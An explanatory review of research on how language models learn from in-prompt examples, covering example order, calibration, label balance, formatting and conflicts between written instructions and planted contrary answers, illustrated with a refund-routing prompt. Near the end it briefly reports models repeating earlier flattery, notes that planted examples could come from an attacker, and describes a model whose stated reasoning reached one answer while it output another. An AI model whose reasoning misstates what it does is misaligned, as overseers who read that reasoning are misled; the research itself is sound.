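Irrelevant edits to the refund desk's prompt should not change where the model sends the toaster message. Such edits include reordering the six example messages, moving them after the customer's message, changing the punctuation, or replacing the examples with six other correctly labelled messages. Early models did badly on tests of this kind, and newer models do better on some of them but not all.

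### Biases towards frequent and recent answers

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) showed four labelled film reviews to a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 and asked it to label others. Reordering the four reviews could raise accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. With only two reviews in the prompt, swapping them lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

They traced much of this to three biases. The model favoured answers that were frequent in the prompt, answers near the end of the prompt, and words common in the training text. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, so the last label outweighed the other three. On factual questions, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four answers in the examples, although one of those four was correct for only 24.7% of the questions.

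Favouring frequent answers can be reasonable. If the six messages were a random sample of the company's mail, five "reply" labels would suggest that most messages need a reply, which is useful to know when a message is unclear. But the company may have picked the six by hand, in which case the labels may not reflect its mail as a whole. And a request as plain as the toaster message should go to a person however many of the examples are labelled "reply".

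### Calibration

Zhao and colleagues noticed that the biases mostly shifted all the probabilities in the same direction. With one prompt, the model reached 94% accuracy if a review was labelled positive only when its probability of being positive was above 68%, instead of the usual 50%.

Their remedy, contextual calibration, estimates the shift without any more labelled data. It puts a query with no content, such as "N/A", after the same examples and sees which label the model prefers. It then divides each label's probability for a real query by its probability for the empty one:

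score(label) = P(label | examples, query) / P(label | examples, "N/A")

The label with the highest score becomes the answer. In one prompt, "N/A" came out as 61.8% positive and therefore 38.2% negative. If a real review came out as 58% positive, its scores would be 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for "positive" and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for "negative", so calibration would change the answer to "negative". Calibration in effect raises the cut-off for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%.

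With four examples in the prompt, calibration raised the largest GPT-3 model's average accuracy at sorting news by topic from 61.0% to 85.9%. The standard deviation across five sets of examples fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. On film reviews, where the model was already accurate, the average rose only from 93.6% to 94.3%. On one question-sorting task, calibration made the smaller model's results less stable, raising the standard deviation from 11.5 to 13.2 points.

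With two labels, calibration moves the cut-off but doesn't change which messages the model scores as most likely to be refund requests, so it can't repair a model that follows the wrong rule. It also has practical limits. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that Zhao and colleagues considered only the first token of each label, which wouldn't distinguish "send to staff" from "send a reply". *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) adds that software that picks new examples for every query has to re-estimate the shift each time. Zhao and colleagues averaged over three empty queries, so this would mean four runs of the model per message instead of one.

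### The order of the examples

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four film reviews on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of several sizes. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. An order that was good for one model was often bad for another. For example, one order scored 88.7% with a GPT-2 model of 1.5 billion weights but 51.6% with the next size down. With most of the bad orders, the model gave far too many queries the same label, as the biases would predict, but calibration still left large differences between orders.

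Newer models show a smaller effect. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, including Google's Gemma-3-27B and OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano. For each task they took ten sets of correct examples, put each set in ten orders, and scored every prompt on 500 queries. The average standard deviation in scores was 2.0 points when the order changed and 2.3 when the examples changed. For GPT-5 nano, the figures were 2.3 and 2.0. Order therefore still mattered about as much as the choice of examples.

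These figures are not directly comparable with the early ranges, which give the gap between the best and worst orders. If scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 2.0 means a typical gap of about 6 points between the best and worst of ten orders. Part of that gap is due to chance. If two equally good orders differ in outcome on 10% of queries, the difference between their scores on 500 queries would have a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Li and colleagues did not test any full-size commercial models, so the effect in the strongest current systems could be smaller still.

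Including many more examples may also help. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Bertsch and colleagues in which models given hundreds of examples became much less sensitive to their order. But order should sometimes matter. If the company changed its policy halfway through the examples, the later ones should count for more.

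### The position of the examples

A prompt for an assistant usually begins with a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, followed by the user's message. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, placed the same block of five examples at the start or end of either the system prompt or the user's message. They tested ten open models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights.

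Examples in the system prompt generally gave the best accuracy, and examples after the query gave the least stable answers. In one case, moving the examples changed 45.5% of a small Qwen model's answers about news topics. Larger models were usually steadier. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, moving the examples from just before the query to the start of the system prompt changed over 20% of the answers from a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, but under 10% of those from the 70-billion-parameter model. On arithmetic, however, the larger Llama model did better with the examples after the query.

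Cobbina and Zhou say the largest change in accuracy was 20 points in one passage and 50 in another, so their counts of changed answers are safer to rely on.

### The balance of answers

Developers often use one model to judge whether another model's answers are acceptable. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B judge the same set of answers to questions about videos, changing only the four examples in its prompt. The table shows the share of answers it accepted on two datasets.

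| Labels in the judge's examples | NExT-QA | MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| One "yes", three "no" | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two of each (average of two sets) | 55.3% | 63.8% |
| Three "yes", one "no" | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Extra "yes" examples made the judge far too lenient, while extra "no" examples had almost no effect. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tended to answer "yes", so a majority of "no" examples first had to offset that tendency. The evidence is weak because they used only one set of examples for each imbalance, and the "yes" set also had a different mix of questions. But in a separate test, a single "yes" example from a set with the usual mix also led to higher acceptance than either of two "no" examples.

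In *BiasICL* (2025), the rate at which models gave positive diagnoses from medical images rose almost linearly with the share of positive examples in the prompt. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) found a weaker majority bias in larger and instruction-trained models. Since the size and even the direction of the effect vary, using three examples of each label is a sensible precaution for the refund desk, even though most of its real mail needs only a reply.

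### Punctuation and layout

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) measures the effect of layout using a grammar that generates equivalent layouts. The grammar varies spacing, capital letters, separators and the numbering of options without changing the words or the examples. With ten layouts sampled for each of 53 tasks, the median gap between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76, with LLaMA-2-13B. For GPT-3.5, 320 layouts gave a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

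A layout that suited one model often didn't suit another, so the layout can change which model scores higher. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points in one layout, it lost by at least 2 points in a second layout about 14% of the time.

Su and colleagues changed only the character that separates the examples, trying 30 punctuation marks and symbols on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. The gap between scores with the best and worst separators was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B, all instruction-trained. Llama-3.1-70B was no less sensitive to the choice than the smaller Llama.

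GPT-4o's gap was even larger, from 78.6% with "@" to 33.0% with "?", but the low score is atypical. Its average across the 30 characters was 69.3%, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. A question mark is also an odd separator and may obscure where one example ends and the next begins. Naming the separator in the prompt made models more robust and raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 14.2 points. A line break also worked well without being named.

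### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Some of these gaps may reflect the way researchers score answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models 12 differently worded and formatted versions of each prompt. The usual scoring method counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. With this method, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the versions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote out its answer and a second model judged it, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

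A judge could hide real differences if it accepted almost everything, and its verdicts can also depend on how it is prompted. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that researchers need to measure this dependence, and in *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), small changes of wording moved the scores by 1 to 5 points. But Hua and colleagues also had people check 600 answers from each of six datasets, and the people largely agreed with the judge. Their case that scoring inflated the differences in average accuracy is therefore strong, at least for changes in wording and answer format, but they did not vary worked examples.

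In the same human check, however, the answer to 27% of the individual questions was right with some of the 12 versions and wrong with others, even though the researchers had switched off random variation.

Strict scoring is also realistic for the refund desk. Its routing software accepts only "person" or "reply", so if a model writes "This should go to a member of staff", the software can't route the message even though the answer is correct.

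### Choosing similar examples

A company with thousands of labelled messages could show the model the ones most like each new query, but similar wording doesn't guarantee the same label. For example, the messages most like "Is the $30 gift card valid in December?" may be refund requests that mention a sum. Chen, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Label Consistency of In-Context Learning*, therefore argue for selecting examples by label as well as meaning. Their method did better than selecting by similarity alone on several benchmarks.

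For reasoning tasks, choosing examples by similarity can work worse than choosing them at random. *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success* (2025) compared the two methods on seven datasets. Similar examples never did better than random ones, and on one dataset they scored 67.7% while random examples scored 76.0%.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested five reasoning models with up to 32 billion weights. For each test problem, they retrieved similar problems with high-quality worked solutions from a collection of 114,000 to use as examples. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points compared with no examples, and three lowered it by up to 35 points. On a set of hard science questions, three examples lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points.

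The models sometimes copied steps that didn't apply. In one case, the example and the query both used the digits 1 to 8. The example's solution split them into two groups with sums near 18, and the model did the same for the query, which was about divisibility by 22 and needed a different method. Wang and colleagues got better results by having the model compare the two problems, extract the useful ideas and then solve the new problem without seeing the old solution. GPT-4.1's accuracy on AIME rose from 34.0% without examples to 48.0% with this procedure. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to about four more correct answers.

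### Correct examples that lower accuracy

The models misused Wang and colleagues' correct examples because those examples looked too much like the query. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied how correct examples can do harm when they differ from the query. They changed an example's input and then gave it the correct answer for the new input.

- In film reviews, they changed the sentiment and the label together. "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" became "I can't say…", with the label "negative".
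- In logic problems, they added distracting facts and shuffled the premises. The reasoning and answer stayed the same.
- In mathematics problems, they added irrelevant numbers, such as the weight of some marbles in a question about how many there were.

The prompts had 32 examples for reviews, 8 for logic and 16 for mathematics. The queries were unchanged. The table gives average accuracy for some of the models.

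| Task and model | No examples altered | Half altered | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, Llama-2-7B | 100.0% | 95.0% | 56.9% |
| Reviews, Llama-3.1-8B | 98.9% | 96.6% | 66.0% |
| Reviews, Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Reviews, Gemma-4-2B | 99.8% | 99.1% | 83.2% |
| Reviews, Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0% | 99.5% | 92.0% |
| Reviews, Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Hard logic, Llama-3.1-8B | 57.8% | 55.5% | 51.9% |
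| Hard logic, Qwen2.5-14B | 74.5% | 70.1% | 67.6% |
| Hard logic, Qwen3.5-27B | 87.1% | 86.3% | 86.6% |
| Complex mathematics, Llama-2-7B | 50.5% | 45.1% | 28.2% |
| Complex mathematics, Llama-2-70B | 53.4% | 53.5% | 55.9% |

Performance fell most in small models and barely changed in the largest recent ones. Llama-2-7B labelled 96.4% of the reviews correctly with no examples, far more than with 32 correct but altered examples. On logic problems, the altered examples often still helped. Qwen2.5-14B scored 56.5% on the hard problems without examples and 11 points higher with eight altered ones.

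A control experiment suggests that the content of the altered reviews contributed to the loss of accuracy. When Qiu and colleagues replaced all the inputs with neutral statements such as "The sun rises in the east", Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell only to 85.6% and Llama-3.1-8B's to 95.1%. Badly formatted answers can't explain the loss on reviews either, because the models could only output a valid label.

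Qiu and colleagues call their explanation contextual evidence shift. In their account, a model uses the examples to infer what kind of input to expect and which features matter, as well as what the task is. A prompt full of reversed reviews may suggest that positive words usually signal a negative label. The effect depends on how much weight the model gives each example:

m = the sum of the weights on the altered examples

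where all the weights add up to 1. If 16 of 32 examples are altered and all count equally, m is 0.5. If each altered example counts three times as much as an unaltered one, m is 0.75, and the model behaves as if most of the prompt were unusual.

Position affected these weights differently across models. With 28 of the 32 reviews altered, Llama-2-7B scored 58.1% when the four intact ones came first and 70.1% when they came last. Llama-3.1-8B did better when they came first, scoring 92.8%, than when they came last, scoring 85.2%.

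If the account is right, altered examples should help with queries altered in the same way, and they usually did. As the share of altered examples rose from none to all, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on altered reviews rose from 48.0% to 88.7%. But Gemma-4-2B's fell from 46.1% to 28.8%, and Qwen3.5-2B's fell from 39.2% to 15.8%. The account doesn't explain these declines. Qiu and colleagues also don't measure the weights independently, so the weights could be chosen after the fact to fit many different results. They describe the account as an abstraction rather than a full explanation of the mechanism.

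The result is no reason to avoid including a few unusual examples to rule out a shortcut. When half the reviews were altered, at random positions, no model lost more than about 5 points, although some small models lost nearly 8 when the altered reviews were all at the start or all at the end. The refund desk could safely add the message "I don't want a refund, I only want to know when the lamp will ship", labelled "reply", but a prompt made up mostly of such messages might teach a small model to label any message containing the word "refund" as "reply".

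### What the remedies remove and what they cost

Besides calibration and careful selection, the company could run each message through several orders of the same examples and average the results. Suppose the toaster message gets a probability of 0.62, 0.44, 0.58, 0.39 and 0.57 for "person" in five orders. The average is 0.52, so the message goes to a person, but only just. The company could also send staff any message whose label changes with the order.

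The company could instead test many orders once and keep the best, which takes less computation in daily use. Li and colleagues found that about 250 labelled queries were enough to choose an order that performed nearly as well as the best of 128. The chosen order did no better than average on another dataset, so the company would have to repeat the test if its mail changed much.

| Remedy | What it reduces | What it leaves | Cost |
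|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | A general lean towards one label | A wrong rule | Access to probabilities, and extra runs |
| Averaging over orders | Accidents of a single order | Biases that all the orders share, such as uneven labels | One run per order for every message |
| Choosing an order by testing | Unusually bad orders | Faults in the examples themselves | Labelled messages and many test runs |
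| Choosing similar examples | Differences between the examples and the query | Misleading labels and copied steps | A labelled collection and a search for every message |

### Reporting a spread instead of one score

Because a score depends partly on incidental choices, Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range across plausible prompts. The company should decide which prompts are plausible before seeing any results, and test all of them on the same messages. A grid like the one Li and colleagues used can separate the effect of order from the effect of the examples. The accuracies below are invented.

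| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example set A | 90% | 94% | 92% |
| Example set B | 84% | 88% | 86% |
| Example set C | 93% | 97% | 95% |

The standard deviation within each row, which measures the effect of order, is 2.0 points, and within each column, which measures the effect of the choice of examples, it is 4.6 points. The company would therefore have more to gain from better examples than from reordering them. It could report an average of 91% and a range of 84% to 97% over nine prompts. It should include the number of prompts because the range tends to widen as more are tried. Testing hundreds of layouts in full would take a lot of computation, so Sclar and colleagues' program, FormatSpread, tests layouts on small batches of queries and concentrates on those most likely to be the best or the worst.

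The company might then choose set C in order 2, but 97% would probably overstate that prompt's accuracy, because the highest score is partly due to luck. To get a fair score, the company would need to test the prompt on new messages. Ahmad and colleagues tried five different examples, one at a time, in a system that answers questions about videos. The best example appeared to raise accuracy by 16.1 points, but the average gain across all five was 5.9 points, too small to distinguish from chance with only five examples.

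The company should also report the share of messages that the model answers correctly with all nine prompts, and look at the messages where its answer changes with the prompt. If the toaster message goes to a person with only two of the nine prompts, the examples have not settled the policy for that kind of message, even if the average accuracy is high.

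## Examples combined with written instructions

If six examples don't make clear where the toaster message should go, the company can add more examples or state the policy in a sentence. That sentence may be as informative as dozens of examples or add almost nothing, depending on how precise it is and how likely it is to be right. It may also contradict the examples, for instance if the company rewrites the policy but forgets to relabel the six messages.

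### How many examples a description is worth

Nguyen and colleagues measure the value of a description by the number of extra examples that would reduce the error by the same amount. If a description and two examples do as well as twelve examples alone, the description is worth ten examples.

They work this out for a task with an exact solution. Each input consists of d numbers, and the response is a weighted sum of them plus some random noise. The learner has to estimate the d coefficients of that sum. A description proposes a value for each coefficient. Its precision is c = 1/τ², where τ is the standard deviation of the true coefficient around the proposed value. The calculation has three steps:

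1. With the description alone, each coefficient still has a variance of 1/c, so the expected squared error of a prediction is d/c.
2. With t examples and no description, a learner that knew almost nothing beforehand has an expected squared error of d/(t − d − 1), provided t is larger than d + 1.
3. The two errors are equal when t = c + d + 1, so the description is worth c + d + 1 examples.

With five coefficients, a description with a precision of 100 and a set of 106 examples both give an error of 0.05. The extra six examples (d + 1, where d is the number of coefficients) are needed because the inputs are random. A small set of random inputs covers some combinations of the coefficients poorly, whereas the description covers them all equally.

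### Descriptions that may be wrong

An instruction may be out of date or meant for another task. Nguyen and colleagues model this by assuming that the description is right with probability p, and that otherwise its proposed values are unrelated to the true ones.

Suppose a description is extremely precise and p is 0.9. Before any examples, the best prediction multiplies the proposed values by 0.9, as a hedge. Take the variance of a coefficient before anything is known as 1. If the description is right, the hedge causes a squared error of 0.1² = 0.01 per coefficient. If it is wrong, the error is 1 + 0.9² = 1.81. The average is

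0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1.81 = 0.19

which equals 1 − p². The description therefore removes 81% of the initial error. When the noise is small compared with the range of possible coefficients, each of the first five examples removes about a fifth of that error. The description is then worth 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 examples, or p²d in general. Making it more precise can't raise its value above this cap.

With a 10% chance of error, a very precise description is thus worth about four examples instead of over a hundred. It regains most of its value once there are enough examples to show whether it is right. The table gives figures from Nguyen and colleagues for five coefficients, where the cap is about 4.7 because the learner starts with some idea of how large the coefficients can be.

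| Description | Value before any examples | Value after 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Precise (c = 100) and certainly right | 106 | 103 |
| Precise, with a 10% chance of being wrong | 4.7 | 83.5 |
| Precise and right, but about only three coefficients | 3.2 | 44.0 |
| Vague (c ≈ 0.52) and certainly right | 4.7 | 0.45 |

The second and fourth descriptions start out worth the same, but adding examples makes the precise one far more useful and the vague one almost worthless. The doubtful description is still worth only 6.7 after five examples, so it needs more than that to recover.

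These numbers come from a simple statistical task, and nobody can directly determine c or d for a refund policy. In the model, a description is also either right or irrelevant, whereas an outdated policy is usually right about most messages. Still, some cap on how much a description can reduce error exists under much weaker assumptions, because a description with a 10% chance of being irrelevant always leaves at least 10% of the initial error. This gives the refund desk a reason to keep examples next to any instruction that nobody has checked lately.

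### How well language models use a description

An ideal learner gets this much from a description, but a language model may get less. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues gave models a list of numbers scattered around an unknown mean and asked for the next number. Some prompts also stated a range in which the mean probably lay. The best prediction is a weighted average of the two sources:

prediction = (c × described mean + n × average of the examples) / (c + n)

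Here c is the number of examples that would be as precise as the description. Suppose the description gives a mean of 510 and two examples average 450. The best prediction is then about 507 if c is 36, and 470 if c is 1.

The table shows the median value of the most precise description (c = 36) when the prompt also included one, two or four examples. The ideal learner's figure was 34.6.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
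|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | 35 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.0 | 35 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5.5 | No figure |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.7 | No figure |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Not tested | 28 |

Three models matched the ideal value with reasoning, but without it no model reached a third of that value, even though the prompt stated the precision. Qwen3.5 9B also came very close to the ideal error when given a description. No figure can be given for it because its predictions from examples alone stopped improving after about 32 examples, so no number of examples equalled the description. The same problem affected gpt-oss-20b, which also made arithmetic mistakes.

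Nguyen and colleagues checked whether the reasoning models had trusted the description only because it happened to be accurate. They gave the same accurate means but stated a lower precision, equal to four examples. The ideal value fell to 13.7, and the three best models' values fell to between 11 and 14, so these models were evidently using the stated precision.

Reasoning also helped when the prompt gave the description a 10% chance of being wrong. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the ideal value for this case, 5.0, while GPT-6 Sol reached 4.8 and Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 3.2. The two models tested without reasoning got about 1.

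Those prompts specified what would be true if the description was wrong, which real instructions rarely do. Another version gave the description a 50% chance of being wrong, in which case the mean was unknown. GPT-6 Sol mostly kept to a fixed 50–50 compromise, however strongly the examples supported or contradicted the description. When the prompt specified the alternative, 90% of the model's answers were close to ideal, compared with 10% when it didn't. The comparison is slightly unfair to the model, because the ideal answer isn't fully defined when the alternative is unspecified. But it suggests that a warning such as "this policy may be out of date" will work better if it also states which policy would apply instead.

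Informal wording also caused problems. When the description gave the mean as one number "give or take" another, Claude Haiku 5.5 repeated the stated mean in 71% of the answers it gave after reasoning. With a "±" sign, it did so in 91%. The model may have treated these phrases as stating the mean itself, which would make the examples irrelevant.

### Notes about a filing policy

Another experiment by Nguyen and colleagues is much more like the refund desk. A company files messages in folder A or folder B according to two of six properties, such as whether a message requests a payment or concerns travel. For a message to go into A, each of the two properties must be present or absent, depending on the rule. There are 15 pairs of properties and four versions of each pair, which makes 60 possible rules. The prompt describes this setup and the possible rules, and may add a note about the actual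 rule.

A broad note names one of the two properties, which leaves 20 possible rules. A specific note might say that messages in A must request a payment and that the other property is travel, which leaves two. The models estimated the probability that each new message belonged in A. The table shows how many examples each note was worth, for models with reasoning switched on.

| Note and number of sorted messages | Ideal learner | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol |
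|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, none | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 or less |
| Broad, four | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Specific, none | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Specific, two | 11.4 | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Specific with a 50% chance of being wrong, none | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Specific with a 50% chance of being wrong, four | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

By itself, the broad note doesn't change any prediction. A quarter of the 60 rules put any given message in folder A, and so do a quarter of the 20 rules that remain after the note is applied.

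The specific note becomes much more valuable with two examples because they usually settle the one question it leaves open. Any payment request shows whether messages about travel go into A. Half of all messages request a payment, so two examples include at least one payment request 75% of the time. With two examples but no note, many of the 60 rules would still be possible. A note and a few examples can therefore help more together than their separate effects would suggest, if the examples cover what the note leaves open.

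GPT-6 Sol did far worse without reasoning. With the specific note and two examples, its average squared error was 0.130, compared with 0.027 for the ideal learner. Yet by the counting method, the note was worth 13.5 examples to the model, compared with 11.4 for the ideal learner, because the model learned so slowly from examples alone that it needed many of them to match the note. A description can therefore seem to be worth many examples because a model uses examples badly, so this measure needs to be read together with the error.

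The refund desk's prompt asks for a one-word answer, so the model can't write out its reasoning first. If the routing software can ignore everything before the final label, letting the model reason first should help it combine the policy sentence with the examples.

### Instructions in unfamiliar words

A correct instruction can also mislead a model if it uses words in a sense that was rare in the model's training data. Tong and colleagues give the example of "revert", which means "reply" in Indian English but usually "undo" in programming. They derive conditions under which examples can overcome such an instruction.

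One misleading instruction lowers the log-odds of the intended task by a fixed amount, and each informative example raises them. If the instruction lowers them by 3 and each example raises them by 0.5, six examples cancel out the instruction, and further examples favour the intended task. Repeating the same instruction next to every example doesn't lower the log-odds further in their model, because the copies carry no new information.

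However, if every example has a different unfamiliar instruction, each instruction can do additional harm. If each example gains 0.5 but loses 0.6, every example the company adds makes matters worse. This could happen if several departments contributed examples, each using its own name for the same task. The result depends on assumptions about how a model treats instructions outside its training, so it's better to use one set of terms throughout than to rely on the examples to clear up the confusion.

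### Instructions against contrary answers

So far, the examples have been correct even when the description was doubtful. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tests a direct conflict between instructions and examples. In each conversation, the user first told the model to answer every question in a certain way, for instance with "USA". Next came 1 to 50 planted assistant answers that disobeyed the instruction, in this case by saying "EU". The model then answered a new question itself.

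Five of the instructions asked for a fixed phrase, and eight asked the model to do a full task, such as translating each question into Russian when the planted answers translated it into French. In others, the conflict was between JavaScript and Python, or between a casual style and an academic one. Camassa and Shiller tested 13 models on each instruction at 12 conversation lengths, with 35 sets of questions at each length.

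On average, the models followed the instruction in 27% of the conversations with fixed phrases and 43% of those with full tasks. The rate varied very widely between models, as this selection shows.

| Model | Fixed phrases | Full tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 62% |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 54% |
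| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 10% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 19% |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |

These figures average over all 12 lengths, half of which had eight or fewer planted answers, so they don't give the failure rate for a conversation of any particular length. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed fixed-phrase instructions half the time or less after a single contrary answer, while Llama 3.3 still followed them 95% of the time after 50.

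General ability was a poor predictor of a model's results. With fixed phrases, scores on two standard tests, one of scientific knowledge and one of instruction-following, were not significantly related to the results. With full tasks, the relation to instruction-following was stronger but still not quite significant, in a sample of only 13 models.

Post-training seems to matter, though. Camassa and Shiller tested OLMo 3.1 32B at three stages. After training on written responses alone, it followed 4% of instructions, both for fixed phrases and for full tasks. Training on people's or models' preferences between two responses raised this to 11% for fixed phrases and 22% for full tasks. The final stage brought no further improvement.

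The order of the prompt may explain part of the effect. The instruction always came first, and the planted answers came between it and the question. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested pairs of conflicting written instructions in realistic prompts and found that models followed the later one more than half the time in 25 of 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting. If models generally favour later text, the planted answers had an advantage unrelated to being examples. A company could avoid this by putting its examples before the policy sentence, which also fits the finding that examples work best early in the prompt.

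### Short phrases and varied answers

Copying heads favour repeated phrases, so their contribution to the conflict could explain the difference between fixed phrases and full tasks. But full tasks also require the model to process the question, which might strengthen the instruction's effect. Camassa and Shiller ran two further tests to separate these explanations.

In one test, the model had to read each question and label it with one word, "science" or "humanities", while the planted answers all said "economics". In the other, the model could ignore the question but had to write varied text, a few sentences about either animals or geography, while the planted answers covered the other subject.

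| Instruction | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "USA" | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| Label the question | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Write about animals | 40% | 94% | 73% |
| Write about geography | 42% | 79% | 51% |
| Average of the full tasks | 38% | 57% | 70% |

For Gemma and GPT-5.2, reading the question helped only a little, while varied text helped a lot. Camassa and Shiller conclude that variety helps a model keep following an instruction. But the varied answers were also longer, so the tests don't separate the effect of variety from that of length. Llama 3.3 showed the opposite pattern, resisting repeated one-word answers better than longer contrary text.

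The refund desk's task is nearly the same as labelling questions with one word. If the company changes the policy sentence but leaves old labels in the examples, the labels will conflict with the policy. In that kind of conflict, two of these three models usually followed the labels.

### What the instruction asks for

Models also followed some instructions more often than others. When the instruction was to say "I love being helpful" and the planted answers said "I hate being helpful", models followed the instruction 32% of the time on average. With the phrases swapped, the average was 18%. They followed an instruction to say that the earth is round 33% of the time, compared with 23% for an instruction to say that it is flat.

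Claude Opus 4.6 had by far the largest gap. It followed the instruction 87% of the time when the instruction asked for the true or agreeable phrase, and 6% of the time when it asked for the false or disagreeable one. In the second case, the planted answers contained the true or agreeable phrase. Under the paper's two-way scoring, the model produced that kind of phrase about 94% of the time there, more often than when the instruction asked for it.

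The model nearly always followed the side that matched its trained default, whether that was the instruction or the examples. These results are therefore more evidence of the default's influence than of whether instructions outrank examples. The neutral choice between "USA" and "EU" is a better test of that, and the published averages imply that Opus followed the instruction there about 60% of the time.

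The effect of content didn't carry over consistently to full tasks. When models had to work a liking or dislike of being helpful into their answers, Opus followed the two instructions at rates only 1 point apart. GPT-5.2 followed the agreeable instruction 48 points more often, while Kimi K2 followed the disagreeable one 51 points more often. A company therefore can't assume that a model will follow a sensible instruction just because it agrees with the model's usual behaviour. In conflicts with safety training, the examples may also come from an attacker.

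### Whether the user seems to accept the contrary answers

A model that follows the planted answers isn't necessarily making a mistake, since it may have inferred a new wish from the user's silence. Someone who asks for "USA", gets "EU" 50 times and never complains may have changed their mind or may not care.

Camassa and Shiller have some evidence on this. They gave six models a version of the "USA" instruction that warned that the researchers would write some of the model's answers, and told the model to follow the instruction once those answers stopped. With this warning, the planted answers carried no information about what the user would accept.

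| Model | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 14% | 54% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 52% |

The average rose by 8 points, but with only six models the 95% confidence interval runs from −25 to +41 points, so the individual results are more informative. If the models had followed the planted answers only because the user seemed to accept them, the warning should have made every model follow the instruction close to 100% of the time. But Gemini barely changed, and Claude Sonnet still followed the instruction less than half the time. The user's apparent acceptance may explain a good part of the Gemma models' behaviour, but it can't explain most of the failures in Gemini and Claude Sonnet.

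Camassa and Shiller attribute Llama's fall to noise in a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 100% to 52% with 15 trials at each conversation length. The warning may have confused the model, or naming "EU" in the instruction may have made that answer more likely. Either way, explaining the conflict to a model doesn't guarantee that it will handle the conflict better.

A model's real answers can also influence what it does next, although it would seldom contradict its instruction 50 times without planted answers. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaced models' earlier answers with neutral text of the same length and found that later performance changed, for better or worse depending on the model and task. In *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026), models tended to repeat earlier refusals and flattery of the user, but were much less prone to repeat factual errors. One early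 lapse could therefore make the next more likely, even if the effect is weaker than that of a long run of identical answers.

### Reasoning during a conflict

Reasoning helped both of the models that Camassa and Shiller tested with it.

| Model | Fixed phrases | Full tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 64% | 92% |
| Hermes-4 70B, without reasoning | 2% | 4% |
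| Hermes-4 70B, with reasoning | 68% | 60% |

The 17% for GPT-5.2 differs from the 10% that the paper reports for the same setting in its comparison of all 13 models, and the paper doesn't explain why. Reasoning adds 47 points if the 17% is right and 54 if the 10% is right, so the conclusion holds either way.

Hermes's written reasoning shows several ways it could still fail. In one conversation, it wrote that the instruction asked for Russian but the earlier answers were in French, concluded that the user had probably made a mistake in the instruction, and answered in French. This is the inference from silence that the objection describes, although Hermes also considered that the earlier answers might be the mistake. In another, it concluded that its programming must prevent it from saying "I hate being helpful". In a third, it identified the conflict, concluded that the answer should be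 "USA", and then wrote "EU".

The third case is the most troubling for anyone who hopes to catch errors by reading a model's reasoning, because the reasoning was correct. Camassa and Shiller picked these cases as illustrations and don't report how often each kind occurs.

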